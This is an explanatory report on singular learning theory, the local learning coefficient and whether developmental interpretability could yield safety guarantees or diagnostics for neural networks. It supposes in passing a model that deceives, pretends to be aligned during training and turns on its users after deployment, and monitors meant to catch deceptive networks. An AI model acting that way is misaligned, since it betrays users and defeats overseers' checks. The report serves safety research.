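# Can singular learning theory support safety guarantees for neural networks?

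## Neural networks as singular statistical models

Singular learning theory (SLT) describes Bayesian learning from large amounts of data in models where different parameter settings can give the same predictions. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed it since about 2001, partly with neural networks in mind. Since 2023, a group of AI safety researchers has applied it to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Their programme, developmental interpretability, studies how structure forms inside a network during training, and relies mainly on a number from SLT called the local learning coefficient. Whether this work could support a guarantee that a trained network is safe depends partly on what that coefficient measures.

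### Parameters, loss and two kinds of learning

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. A textbook example may have a handful of parameters, and the largest systems may have trillions. The network consists of layers, and each layer consists of units. A unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. One common choice, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. An older one, tanh, maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. For a fixed layout with d parameters, a complete setting of the parameters is a point w in d-dimensional space.

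The loss measures how badly a given setting fits the data. In SLT it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer, averaged over examples. This covers the usual choices in machine learning, including squared error and cross-entropy, as Lau, Furman and colleagues note in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023). The training loss Lₙ(w) is the average over the n training examples, while the population loss L(w) is the average over the whole distribution they came from. SLT describes the geometry of L, which nobody can compute exactly for real data because the distribution is unknown. Even L covers only inputs from that distribution.

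Engineers usually train networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The training program starts from one random setting of the parameters, computes the direction in which the loss on a small random batch of examples falls fastest, and moves the parameters a short step that way. It repeats this with other batches, perhaps millions of times, and ends at a single point in parameter space.

Bayesian learning assigns a weight to every parameter setting and updates all the weights with each example. The initial weights come from a prior φ(w), a probability distribution over parameter settings before any data is seen. For each example, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each setting by the probability that setting gave the example, then rescales the weights to add up to one. After n examples, the resulting distribution, called the posterior, gives w a weight proportional to φ(w)·exp(−nLₙ(w)).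 As n grows, small differences in loss produce large differences in weight. If two settings start with equal weight and one has an average loss lower by 0.01, then after 1,000 examples it has about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times the weight of the other.

SGD is not Bayesian updating, because it moves a single point through parameter space and never compares the posterior mass of whole regions. Progress is also measured differently, in training steps for SGD and in number of examples for Bayesian learning. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, points out that Watanabe's theorem is Bayesian while gradient descent is not. Daniel Murfet, the mathematician who did most to bring SLT to alignment, said in a 2024 episode of the podcast AXRP, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, that carrying predictions over from the posterior to SGD has no rigorous justification so far,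 though experiments can test the predictions.

### Why networks are singular

Much of classical statistics assumes a regular model, in which different parameters give different predictions and every small parameter change alters the predictions to first order. Formally, the second condition is that the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the predicted probabilities respond to small parameter changes, is positive definite. Fitting a straight line to scattered points is regular because any change of slope or intercept moves the line. In a regular model, the population loss is shaped like a bowl around one best point, and with enough data the posterior narrows to a bell curve over that point. A model that fails either condition is singular.

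ReLU networks are singular because their weights can be rescaled without changing the output. Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, leaves the output unchanged, so a whole curve of parameter settings computes the same function. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) uses this rescaling to prove that the Fisher matrix of a ReLU network with at least one hidden layer is degenerate at every setting, apart from trivial ones where all the hidden weights and biases are zero. Permutation is a second symmetry, since swapping two hidden units in the same layer, together with all their connections, also leaves the output unchanged.

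If that were the whole story, it would be a technicality. Rescaling and permutation apply across the entire parameter space, whatever the network has learned, and one could in principle treat all equivalent settings as one and carry on as before. Murfet called these symmetries boring in the AXRP interview. The theory earns its keep on degeneracies that vary from place to place. (A degeneracy is a way of varying the parameters that leaves the network's behaviour unchanged.)

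Tanh networks show the difference well because tanh has no rescaling symmetry. *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with one hidden layer and no redundant units. A unit is redundant if its outgoing weights are all zero, if its incoming weights are all zero (so that it outputs a constant), or if it duplicates another unit up to sign. Without redundancy, the only other settings that compute the same function come from permuting units and flipping the signs of all of a unit's weights and its bias. Ten hidden units have about 3.7 billion equivalent settings, but these are isolated points with no path of equivalent settings between them. If equivalent settings are counted as one, the functions of such networks form a smooth surface without singularities. Degeneracy appears only where some unit is redundant, and those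 settings have measure zero, so a random draw would land on one with probability zero.

That looks like an objection to the whole subject. Why build a theory of neural networks on settings that almost never occur?

Settings with redundant units are rare, but learning does not draw settings at random, and the optimal settings can all be redundant. Suppose that a tanh network with three hidden units generated the data, and the model has five. Bioli and colleagues record that a five-unit network without redundancy computes something no smaller network can, so every perfect solution in the five-unit model must contain redundant units. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023) describes the settings equivalent to a redundant one as a union of many intersecting pieces, with directions along which the loss is flat. Real data seldom come from a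 small network of the same design, so exact redundancy is an idealisation, but there is evidence for something close to it. Watanabe notes in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework* (2024) that in deep learning the curvature matrix of the loss near a trained solution generally has a rank far below the number of parameters, so the loss is flat or nearly flat in a great many directions.

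The smallest example is a network with one tanh unit, which computes a·tanh(bx), where b is the incoming weight and a is the outgoing weight. Suppose the target is always zero. The network fits it perfectly whenever a = 0 or b = 0, so the perfect solutions form two lines that cross at the origin of the (a, b) plane. Elsewhere on these lines, one parameter can vary while the other must stay at zero. At the origin, either parameter can vary, but not both at once. The set of solutions is not a smooth curve there, and geometers call such a point a singularity.

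Solutions can also differ in their number of free directions, along which the parameters can change without raising the loss. Murfet gives the example of a model with ten parameters and several local minima. Near the best minimum, the loss looks like a sum of ten squares, so any small change to the parameters raises it. Near another minimum, where the loss is slightly higher, it looks like a sum of eight squares, which leaves two directions free. A Bayesian learner has to trade off the better fit of the first against the greater freedom of the second, and describing that tradeoff requires a measure of degeneracy.

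### The learning coefficient

The learning coefficient, λ, is based on volume because counting free directions is too crude. As a tolerance ε approaches zero, the share of parameter space with a loss less than ε above the best achievable shrinks roughly like ε^λ. A small λ means that nearly optimal settings are plentiful.

A first example is a model with a single weight w that computes wx when the right answer is always zero. Its excess loss is w², up to a constant factor. If w ranges from −1 to 1, the excess loss is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε, which is a share √ε of the interval. This share equals ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. When ε is 0.0001, the share is 1 per cent.

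Now suppose that the excess loss is w⁴. (A tanh unit whose incoming and outgoing weights must both equal w behaves this way for small w, if the target is zero.) Then w must lie within ε^(1/4) of zero, so λ = 1/4, and at the same tolerance of 0.0001 the share is 10 per cent. The loss is flatter near zero than any parabola, but there is still only one best point and no perfectly flat direction, so counting free directions would not detect the extra flatness.

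The third case has two parameters, u and v, and an excess loss of (u+v)². It arises when two identical units have outgoing weights u and v, since only the sum affects the output. If both range from −1 to 1, the nearly optimal settings form a thin strip along the diagonal v = −u, which takes up a share √ε − ε/4 of the square. For small ε the first term dominates, so λ = 1/2, the same as for one parameter. The second parameter does not increase λ because raising u and lowering v by the same amount does not change the output. If the excess loss is u² + v² instead, both parameters contribute to λ. The nearly optimal settings then fill a small disc, which takes up a share πε/4 of the square, so λ = 1.

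The disc example generalizes to any regular model. With d parameters, the loss near the optimum is a sum of d squares, up to a change of coordinates, and the nearly optimal settings fill an ellipsoid whose width in every direction is proportional to √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. In a singular model that can represent the true distribution, λ is at most d/2 and often much lower. Murfet and colleagues therefore interpret 2λ as an effective number of parameters, which can be fractional, as in the w⁴ model, where it is 1/2.

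The full volume law also includes a logarithmic factor. Lau and colleagues give the volume to leading order as c·ε^λ·(−log ε)^(m−1), where c is a constant and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. In all the cases above, m = 1 and the logarithm drops out. It appears for the two crossing lines, where the excess loss behaves like a²b². Levine calculates an area of order √ε·log(1/ε) for this case, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

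To find λ by hand, one changes coordinates until the excess loss becomes a plain product of even powers. Heisuke Hironaka's theorem on resolving singularities shows that this is always possible for analytic functions. The exponents then give λ as a fraction. The algebra is hard for actual networks. Mathematicians have exact values for networks without nonlinear functions and for some special cases with one hidden layer. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) reports that general formulas remain largely unknown even for one hidden layer, and supplies an upper bound instead.

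The exponent λ matters for two reasons. First, it measures simplicity in an information-theoretic sense. Lau and colleagues show that each halving of an already small tolerance means it takes about λ more bits to specify the nearly optimal region, so a solution with a low λ is simple in that sense. Second, in Watanabe's theory, λ governs how the free energy, his measure of a region's total posterior weight, grows with the amount of data.

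### The local version

The λ defined so far describes the whole parameter space, but a trained network is a single point in that space. Lau and colleagues therefore defined the local learning coefficient (LLC), an idea already implicit in Watanabe's work. For a local minimum w* of the population loss, they consider a ball around w* small enough that no point inside has a lower loss. Within this ball, some points have a loss that exceeds that of w* by less than ε. The LLC, written λ(w*), is the exponent that governs how fast the volume of these points shrinks as ε approaches zero.

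The LLC can differ between solutions that have the same loss. For example, the made-up one-parameter loss w²(w−1)⁴ is zero at both w = 0 and w = 1. Near 0 it behaves like w², so the LLC is 1/2; near 1 it behaves like (w−1)⁴, so the LLC is 1/4. The result also depends on the size of the ball. Around 0, a ball of radius 0.5 gives 1/2, but one of radius 1.5 also contains the solution at 1 and gives 1/4. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) explains that widening the ball can never raise the coefficient, because a region's coefficient is the lowest value at any of its lowest-loss points.

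Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates. Curvature lacks this property, since rescaling a ReLU unit changes the curvature of the loss without changing the function. But the LLC ignores constant factors. A loss of 100w² has a tenth as many nearly optimal settings as w² at every small tolerance, yet both have the same λ.

The local learning coefficient (LLC) depends on both the network and the distribution of inputs and answers. In a regular model with d parameters, the coefficient λ is d/2 whatever the true distribution, but in a singular model, changing the distribution changes the population loss and can change the coefficient for the same weights. For large networks, researchers can only estimate the LLC, by sampling parameters near the trained ones.

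### From Watanabe to Timaeus

Watanabe introduced the learning coefficient in a 2001 paper and set out the theory in a 2009 book, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*. For years, Watanabe, his students and a few collaborators, most of them in Japan, did nearly all the work on the subject. Murfet, an algebraic geometer at the University of Melbourne, took it up after the success of the Go program AlphaGo and early results on how performance improves with scale persuaded him that deep learning had some scientific depth. He told AXRP that when he first opened Watanabe's book, he thought geometry could not possibly be useful for statistics and put the book away again.

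When Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, an alignment researcher, asked Murfet whether SLT had anything to offer alignment research, Murfet first said no. He changed his mind after reading more about the problem, and by mid-2023 he had sketched an analogy with developmental biology, in which a network acquires its structure in stages, as an embryo does. Oldenziel, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and others turned this into developmental interpretability.

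A summit from June 19 to July 1, 2023 formally brought the two fields together, with a week of tutorials streamed from the Topos Institute and a week of research talks. In the announcement, *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*, Lin wrote that understanding the knowledge inside an AI system, and how training constructs it, would not solve alignment on its own, but that significant progress would probably need breakthroughs in that understanding. Timaeus, a research organisation devoted to this work, launched in late October. Its first progress report listed among its main uncertainties whether anyone could estimate the central quantities of SLT at sufficient scale, and whether the theory's predictions held for realistic models. In his 2024 review, Watanabe presented alignment to theoretical physicists as the newest use of the algebraic theory.

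In June 2026, researchers from Timaeus and the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute announced a joint nonprofit, Sequent (Clark, *Import AI 461*, 2026). Its founders include Murfet, Hoogland and van Wingerden. It has since changed its name to Resolution, and SLT is now one of several lines of research there, supported by a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving (Resolution, *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*).

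## What has been promised, and what would count as a guarantee

Proponents of SLT in alignment have promised results ranging from a better warning system to a way of building chosen values into a network. They hedged most of these promises, only some of which amount to a guarantee.

### From early warnings to chosen values

On July 3, 2023, two days after the summit ended, *Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, 2023) described the programme, which aimed to build tools for detecting, locating, interpreting and preventing the sudden onset of dangerous capabilities. Nine days later, *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) set out the full agenda and divided its goals into mundane and profound ones.

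The mundane goals are to detect when a network's structure changes during training, identify the weights involved, and relate the change to the structures already present. People who test networks or study their internal workings would then know when and where to look. In the best case, developers could intervene before a network acquires misaligned values or a capacity for deception, or abort the training run. The profound goal is to understand a trained network as a kind of program, partly through the record of the transitions that formed it.

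The agenda concentrated on transitions because its working hypothesis was that enough of a network's structure forms during them to make them a good way of organising the subject. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made a stronger case for this focus in a comment on the agenda. He argued that a network changes slowly between transitions, so observers can extrapolate its behaviour, but that extrapolation fails at a transition, which is when a safety team most needs a warning.

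Hoogland and colleagues called their account "a nice story involving some pretty math" and listed four ways it could fail. Transitions might produce too few of the important structures, or happen too often for anyone to sort them. A single transition might involve most of the network, leaving researchers to interpret the whole thing again. Or the structures might be so isolated that understanding each one would not explain the whole network. They planned to spend six months on sanity checks.

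Timaeus made a similar promise when it announced itself on October 22, 2023. It said that detecting, locating and understanding transitions could lead to evaluation tools that prevent dangerous capabilities, values and behaviours from developing. It also acknowledged the strongest criticism it knew of, that nobody could yet say how common transitions are or whether they make a good target for alignment. An evaluation can give developers a reason to stop, but prevention also requires that the tool misses nothing important and that the developers act on the results.

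The ambitions had grown by September 2025, when Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, compared AI with the steam engine of the early 1800s, which engineers had improved by tinkering. In 1817 a steamboat's boiler exploded at Norwich and killed ten people. A House of Commons committee recommended wrought iron instead of cast iron, safety valves and pressure tests, and asked for long-term research into the effects of pressure and temperature. Thermodynamics came decades later. Hoogland likens guardrails and tests for dangerous capabilities to the valves and pressure tests, and presents SLT as a start on AI's equivalent of thermodynamics.

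Hoogland calls the most ambitious use of that theory patterning. Physicists can sometimes start from the properties they want in a material and work back to a recipe. Developers would likewise work out which changes to the training data produce a model with the capabilities and values they have chosen. (That alignment methods work by shaping the training data is also the starting point of *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper.)

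Hoogland presented patterning as a hope and was open about the obstacles, including the gap between Bayesian learning and SGD. Even for a Bayesian learner, Hoogland said only that SLT "solves" generalisation to new data from the training distribution, using quotation marks because the result depends on large-sample conditions. For data from other distributions, the idea is to calculate how behaviour responds to a small change in the distribution, then add higher-order corrections and hope that a few are enough.

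The steam engine also supports the more modest conclusion that some safety measures don't need a theory, and that a theory alone is not enough to guarantee safety. Valves and pressure tests came before thermodynamics and did not depend on it. Thermodynamics alone is not enough to certify a boiler, because someone still has to measure the thickness of the plate. Timaeus researchers wrote in 2025 that the scientific progress they seek would not be enough to guarantee safety on its own.

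Garrett Baker made the most direct proposal for a guarantee in late 2023. Baker's idea was that human brains and trained networks are both shaped in large part by learning. If SLT could be developed far enough to relate the conditions of a learning process to its result, one might prove an upper limit on how much the values learned by two systems can differ. If one of those systems is a human brain, that limit would be an alignment guarantee. In Baker's example, Alice is a very ethical human and Bob is an AI, and the goal is to solve for the rewards and environment that would teach Bob to do what Alice considers good.

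This plan depends on several things that do not exist. SLT would have to cover reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, because brains seem to learn more that way than from labelled examples. Baker also wanted better data on the brain from attempts to emulate one in software. The guarantee would have to hold from early in training, through further training, and after the AI began to reflect on its own values. Baker called these steps hopes and offered no proof.

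### Guarantees and diagnostics

In this report, a guarantee is a proved statement that bounds a specified harm under conditions that someone can check for the system in question. It must also specify which situations it covers and with what probability the bound holds. An engineer's formula for the pressure that a cylinder can hold comes close. It addresses a specific failure, bursting, and covers every pressure up to a stated limit. It depends on the thickness and strength of the metal, which an inspector can measure. Without those measurements, the formula would still be true, but nobody could use it to tell whether a particular cylinder was safe. A safety margin allows for possible measurement error.

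A diagnostic is a measurement that gives evidence about a property, with error rates established by testing. Suppose a monitor flags 95 of 100 networks that researchers have trained to deceive, and 2 of 100 honest ones. It would be valuable even if nobody knew why it worked. But the 5 per cent miss rate applies only to networks like those 100. The rate might be much higher for networks that came to deceive in some other way, and the test results would not show it.

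Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on theories of safe agents, described something in between in an interview with Will Petillo. Kosoy said a good theory should yield algorithms that are provably safe, or at least safe if some well-supported conjecture is true. Cryptographers similarly prove a system secure on the assumption that a certain problem is hard. Kosoy wants a theory because measured trends can mislead. A trend may look steady until a phase transition that the data gave no sign of. The error rates of a diagnostic could mislead in the same way.

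### Three theorems for comparison

The agnostic PAC-learning theorem is a standard result about yes-or-no classifiers. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"; "agnostic" means that none of the functions available to the learner has to be exactly right.) The theorem assumes that the learner picks the function with the fewest training errors. Let d, the VC dimension, be the largest number of inputs that the available functions can label in every possible way. If the learner trains on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² independent examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new examples from the same distribution will be within ε of the lowest error rate among the available functions.

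All four parts are present, and the theorem holds for any distribution. But it bounds the average error, so a model with a 1 per cent error rate may still fail on every input where failure is disastrous. It also requires an enormous amount of data for neural networks, because d grows at least in proportion to the number of parameters. If d is a trillion and ε is 0.01, the formula gives ten quadrillion examples, up to a constant factor.

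Infra-Bayesianism is Kosoy's theory of agents in a world too complex for them to model fully. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent rates an action by its worst expected result within the set. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's own movements fairly well, but it can at best narrow the behavior of the people around it down to a set of probability distributions.

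The newest result in this line is in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026). In each of T rounds, the learner picks an option, an adversary picks any distribution of outcomes that the true hypothesis allows, and the learner sees the outcome and collects a reward. The regret is the total reward that the best option would secure against the worst permitted adversary, minus the learner's expected total. Kosoy and Pathak prove that their algorithm's regret grows no faster than √T, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per round tends to zero. The proof assumes that the true hypothesis belongs to the learner's class and that the rewards and the constraints on outcomes are linear. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) had already proved a √T bound on regret for a broader class, though without an efficient algorithm. The new algorithm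 runs in polynomial time, but several small extensions of the problem are NP-hard, so they probably have no efficient algorithm.

This bound is attractive for safety because it holds even when an adversary chooses what the environment does within the constraints. But it applies to an expected total, with no stated probability for a single run, and it treats harm as lost reward that later rounds can make up for, although some harms are irreversible. Kosoy and Pathak write that the known results of learning theory are probably insufficient to solve alignment, and they call their own result a small step.

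*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) bounds the probability of harm itself. It assumes that one of a set of rival theories of the world is true, but nobody knows which, so it judges an action by the highest probability of harm that any reasonably credible theory predicts. A Bayesian system weighs the theories by the data and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all likelier ones. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest prediction among the theories kept. This holds at all times and for every action under consideration, even if the data come from a changing source. For example, if the true theory has a prior weight of 1 in 1,000 and δ is 1 per cent, α must be below 1 in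 100,000.

This bound has the form a safety guarantee should have, but its conditions are hard to check. The true theory must be among the candidates, and choosing α requires a lower limit on the true theory's prior weight. Someone also has to define harm and calculate the posterior, both of which Bengio and colleagues list among the open problems. A guardrail based on the bound can also be too cautious. They tested it in a simulated game with ten options. The game ended in an explosion if a reward came out too high. With a small α, the guardrail blocked almost every action.

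### Why Baker chose SLT, and what Kosoy found missing

None of these theorems describes the networks that companies train, which was much of the reason Baker preferred SLT to infra-Bayesianism. The infra-Bayesian programme starts with an account of good reasoning, proves regret bounds, and then aims to design a system that satisfies them. Baker thought this relied on too many speculative assumptions, and objected that nobody had working examples of the agents it describes. The programme also assumes that values take the form of a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, whereas Baker would rather learn what form values take from brains and networks.

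SLT assumes much less about minds and applies to a wide range of existing learning machines. Baker had dismissed it too, until Nina Rimsky and Dmitry Vaintrob found in a weekend project that some of its predictions held closely for a small network trained on modular addition.

Baker acknowledged that SLT has little to offer on reinforcement learning so far, and that it works poorly when no setting of the model's parameters matches the truth, which is the case infra-Bayesianism was designed for. In effect, Baker chose SLT because it deals with real networks, even though it gives no bound on harm and infra-Bayesianism has proven bounds for agents that nobody has built.

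Kosoy also thinks well of SLT, and told Petillo that the people working on it are much more closely connected to experiments than Kosoy is. In a review posted as a comment on Hoogland and colleagues' agenda around the end of 2024, Kosoy called developmental interpretability one of the most interesting research agendas in alignment, but said that SLT lacks two key pieces.

One is the relation between Bayesian inference and SGD. Exact Bayesian inference is computationally intractable, so no real network learns that way. Kosoy suggested extending SLT to an algorithm that computers can run, perhaps a random sampling method that approaches the Bayesian answer given enough time. Some geometric quantity might then govern how long that takes, much as the learning coefficient governs how much data a learner needs.

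The other missing piece is an account of what makes neural networks special. SLT applies to singular models in general, most of which are useless for language or vision. Kosoy speculated that transformers, the design behind today's language models, might be nearly optimal learners in some sense that mathematicians could make precise. Alternatively, the learning coefficient of particular network designs might match another measure of simplicity that has independent support.

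Kosoy wrote that with both pieces in place, SLT would straightforwardly become the theory for understanding deep learning. Kosoy also wanted the agenda to focus on generalisation rather than phase transitions, because developers need to know which conditions guarantee that an alignment method generalises correctly, or at least rule out catastrophic failures. But even if a complete theory of deep learning predicted what a network learns, somebody would still have to show that what it learned is safe.

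### Six premises between the theorems and a safe network

An argument that starts from Watanabe's theorems and concludes that a particular trained network is safe needs at least these premises:

1. **The formulas hold at real sizes.** The theorems describe what happens as the number of examples grows without limit, and every real training set is finite.

2. **SGD behaves like the posterior.** In AXRP's *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (2024), Hoogland said that a lot of the work consists of seeing how far the Bayesian predictions carry over to SGD.

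3. **Researchers can measure the local learning coefficient.** A safety argument needs to know how far the estimates for large networks can be from the true value.

4. **Changes in the coefficient mark the changes that matter.** If a network could acquire a dangerous capability while the coefficient stayed level, a monitor based on it would miss the event. A signal that arrives too late for anyone to act is not much better.

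5. **Researchers can read structure from it.** A change in one number may reveal that the network has learned something, but not whether it has learned arithmetic or deception. For that, they need finer measurements of the same geometry.

6. **What they read settles how the network behaves in new situations.** Hoogland's 2025 talk gives the standard worry: two models behave identically in training, but one of them is only pretending to be aligned and turns on its users after deployment.

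A guarantee needs a definition of the harm and all six premises, each backed by a proof or by a check on the network in question. If each premise had a 90 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all six were true would be 53 per cent.

A diagnostic needs fewer assumptions than a guarantee. If some number calculated from a network reliably changed before the network became dangerous, its users would need to know how often this warning fails, but not whether SGD resembles Bayesian learning or whether the number equals Watanabe's λ. Without the theorems, however, past tests would be their only reason to trust it on a new kind of network.

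## What Watanabe's theorems prove and what they assume

Arguments about neural networks rely mostly on two of Watanabe's formulas. One gives a model's free energy after n examples, and the other gives the average error of a Bayesian learner on new examples. In both, the learning coefficient λ replaces half the number of parameters. Both formulas describe the limit of large n, and Watanabe proved them under conditions that real networks only partly meet.

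### Free energy and prediction error

The posterior weights φ(w)·exp(−nLₙ(w)), added up over the whole parameter space before rescaling, give the probability that the model, averaged over its prior, assigned to the training data. The free energy Fₙ is minus the natural logarithm of this total, so it is low when the model predicted the data well. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, gives it as

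Fₙ = n·Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + Rₙ

Here w₀ is a setting with the lowest possible population loss. The first term is the total training loss at w₀, and the other terms are the extra loss from having to learn w₀ instead of knowing it from the start. λ and m are the learning coefficient and the multiplicity from the volume law. The remainder Rₙ depends on which examples were sampled, but it does not grow with n, because its probability distribution approaches a fixed one.

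The λ log n term comes from the volume law. After n examples, parameter settings whose average loss exceeds the best by much more than 1/n have lost almost all their weight. The settings within 1/n of the best fill about n^(−λ) of parameter space, and the negative logarithm of that fraction is λ log n. For a regular model the term is (d/2) log n, which is the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion that Gideon Schwarz published in 1978.

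The second formula concerns prediction. A Bayesian learner averages the predictions of all settings, weighted by the posterior. Let Gₙ be the expected loss of this averaged prediction on a new example. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, gives its average over all possible training sets:

E[Gₙ] = L(w₀) + λ/n + o(1/n)

The last term stands for anything that becomes negligible beside 1/n as n grows.

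The average of Gₙ equals the average rise in free energy from n examples to n + 1, and λ log n rises by about λ/n over that step. This makes the second formula plausible but does not prove it, because a bounded remainder could also change by 1/n from one example to the next. Watanabe therefore derives the formula separately, from the shape of the posterior near the optimum.

Suppose that a network has a million parameters and a λ of 1,000, and learns from a million examples. The predicted excess loss is 0.001, whereas the classical formula, d/(2n), gives 0.5. Because these losses are logarithms of probabilities, an excess of 0.5 means that the learner typically gives the right answer only 61 per cent of the probability that w₀ gives it. With an excess of 0.001 the figure is 99.9 per cent. A regular model of the same size would need 500 million examples to do as well. (The 0.5 is not a serious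 forecast, since the classical formula assumes far more examples than parameters.)

### How the proof works

The proof reduces a complicated integral to an elementary one. If we ignore for now the difference between training loss and population loss, the task is to find how the integral of φ(w)·exp(−nK(w)) shrinks as n grows, where K(w) is the excess loss L(w) − L(w₀).

With one parameter, suppose K(w) = w^(2k) and the prior behaves like |w|^h near zero. Substituting t = n·w^(2k) moves n outside the integral, so for large n the integral is a constant times n^(−(h+1)/(2k)), and λ = (h+1)/(2k). A flat prior has h = 0, so the formula gives the earlier values of 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴.

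The calculation extends to several parameters if K is a product of even powers, one for each coordinate. Each coordinate then has its own ratio (h+1)/(2k). λ is the smallest of these ratios, because the corresponding power of n shrinks most slowly and so dominates the integral. The multiplicity m is the number of coordinates that share the smallest ratio. Each of these coordinates beyond the first multiplies the integral by log n, and so lowers the free energy by log log n. For the crossing lines, where K = a²b², both ratios are 1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The effect of m is usually small, since log log n is only 2.6 at a million examples. It can still separate two solutions with the same λ, and Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, counts the one with the larger m as more singular.

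For other loss functions, Hironaka's theorem guarantees coordinates, often different ones on different patches of the space, in which K is such a product times a factor that never reaches zero. Changing coordinates also rescales volumes by a factor of the same form, whose exponents are h.

For the disc, K = x² + y². Setting x = u and y = uv gives K = u²(1 + v²). The factor 1 + v² is never zero, so it does not affect λ. The factor u² gives k = 1 and the stretching factor |u| gives h = 1, so λ = (1+1)/2 = 1, which agrees with the area of the disc. A second patch with x and y swapped covers the remaining points and gives the same answer.

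Watanabe works through a harder case from a small neural network with three parameters, where K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. On one of four patches, substituting c = ab(bs − 1), so that s replaces c as a coordinate, gives K = a²b⁴(1 + s²) and a stretching factor of |ab²|. The ratio is 1 for a and 3/4 for b. No patch has a lower ratio than 3/4, so λ = 3/4, half the 3/2 of a regular model with three parameters.

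The remaining difficulty is that a learner has access to the training loss, not the population loss. The gap between them, divided by the square root of K, measures how far sampling error has shifted the loss at each setting. At the optimal settings this quantity is zero divided by zero. In Hironaka's coordinates a common factor cancels, and the quantity approaches a well-behaved random function with Gaussian values. Pepin Lehalleur's lecture slides *Singular learning theory* (2024) present this as the step that lets Watanabe reuse the older calculation for the noiseless integral. In the region that matters for the integral, nK is of order one and so is the effect of the noise, so the noise contributes to Rₙ and leaves λ unchanged.

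### Networks with a known λ

Finding the right coordinates for a single model can require a whole paper. In *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025), Miki Aoyagi, who has calculated many of the known values of λ, explains that the singular points are not isolated and that a standard shortcut based on the polynomial's exponents fails. Mathematicians have nevertheless found λ for several kinds of mixture model, matrix factorisations, Boltzmann machines and hidden Markov models, according to Watanabe's list.

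The most useful case for deep learning is the deep linear network, which multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another, with no nonlinear functions in between. The result is a linear function, but the loss is still singular in the weights because many sets of matrices have the same product. Aoyagi published the learning coefficient for these networks in 2024. *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (2024) explains that the calculation assumes that the true function is also linear and that the network can represent it. Lau and colleagues describe deep linear networks as the most realistic setting with theoretical values for the learning coefficient, and they tested their estimator against those values.

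The version with two weight matrices shows how λ depends on the data. A network with 100 inputs, 50 hidden units and 100 outputs has 10,000 weights, ignoring biases, so the classical penalty would use 5,000 in place of λ. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (Wang and Yang, 2026) gives a formula for λ that depends on the rank of the true matrix, which is the number of independent directions in its output. For this network, λ is 2,187.5 if the true matrix is zero, 2,550 if its rank is 10, and 3,750 if its rank is 50.

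At rank 50, the network has no spare capacity. The hidden layer can change its coordinates in 2,500 independent ways without affecting the output. That leaves 7,500 dimensions, and λ is half of that, 3,750. Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, proves a similar result for some networks whose nonlinear functions are polynomials. At certain points, λ is half the number of parameters left after subtracting the symmetries, and m = 1. Some of these points correspond to singularities in the set of functions that the network can compute. Graziani shows that neither λ nor anything else calculated from the immediate surroundings of a single parameter setting can distinguish such a point from an ordinary one.

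For ReLU networks, Wang and Yang use an upper bound on λ from earlier work by Nagayasu and Watanabe. If a smaller ReLU network generated the data, λ is at most half the number of parameters in the smallest network that could have generated them, however large the trained network is. In the example above, 1,000 would be an upper bound on λ if a network with 2,000 parameters could generate the data. But a developer rarely knows the size of the smallest such network, and for real data there may be no such network.

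*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that computes the learning coefficient λ exactly for any two-parameter polynomial loss with rational coefficients. Researchers have used sampling to estimate learning coefficients for groups of weights in transformers, but the same paper notes that there are no exact values to compare these estimates with.

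### Competition between regions

The free energy formula also applies to the neighbourhood of a single local minimum, with that minimum's own loss, local learning coefficient and multiplicity. Subtracting one neighbourhood's free energy from another's gives the logarithm of the posterior odds between them. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, write the log odds of region A over region B as

n·(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A)·log n + smaller terms

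where L_A and L_B are the training losses at the two minima.

Among solutions with equal loss, the posterior puts more weight on the one with the lower local learning coefficient. This is called internal model selection. For example, with coefficients of 10 and 12 and n = 1,000,000 examples, the posterior puts n², or a trillion, times more weight on the simpler solution, ignoring smaller terms.

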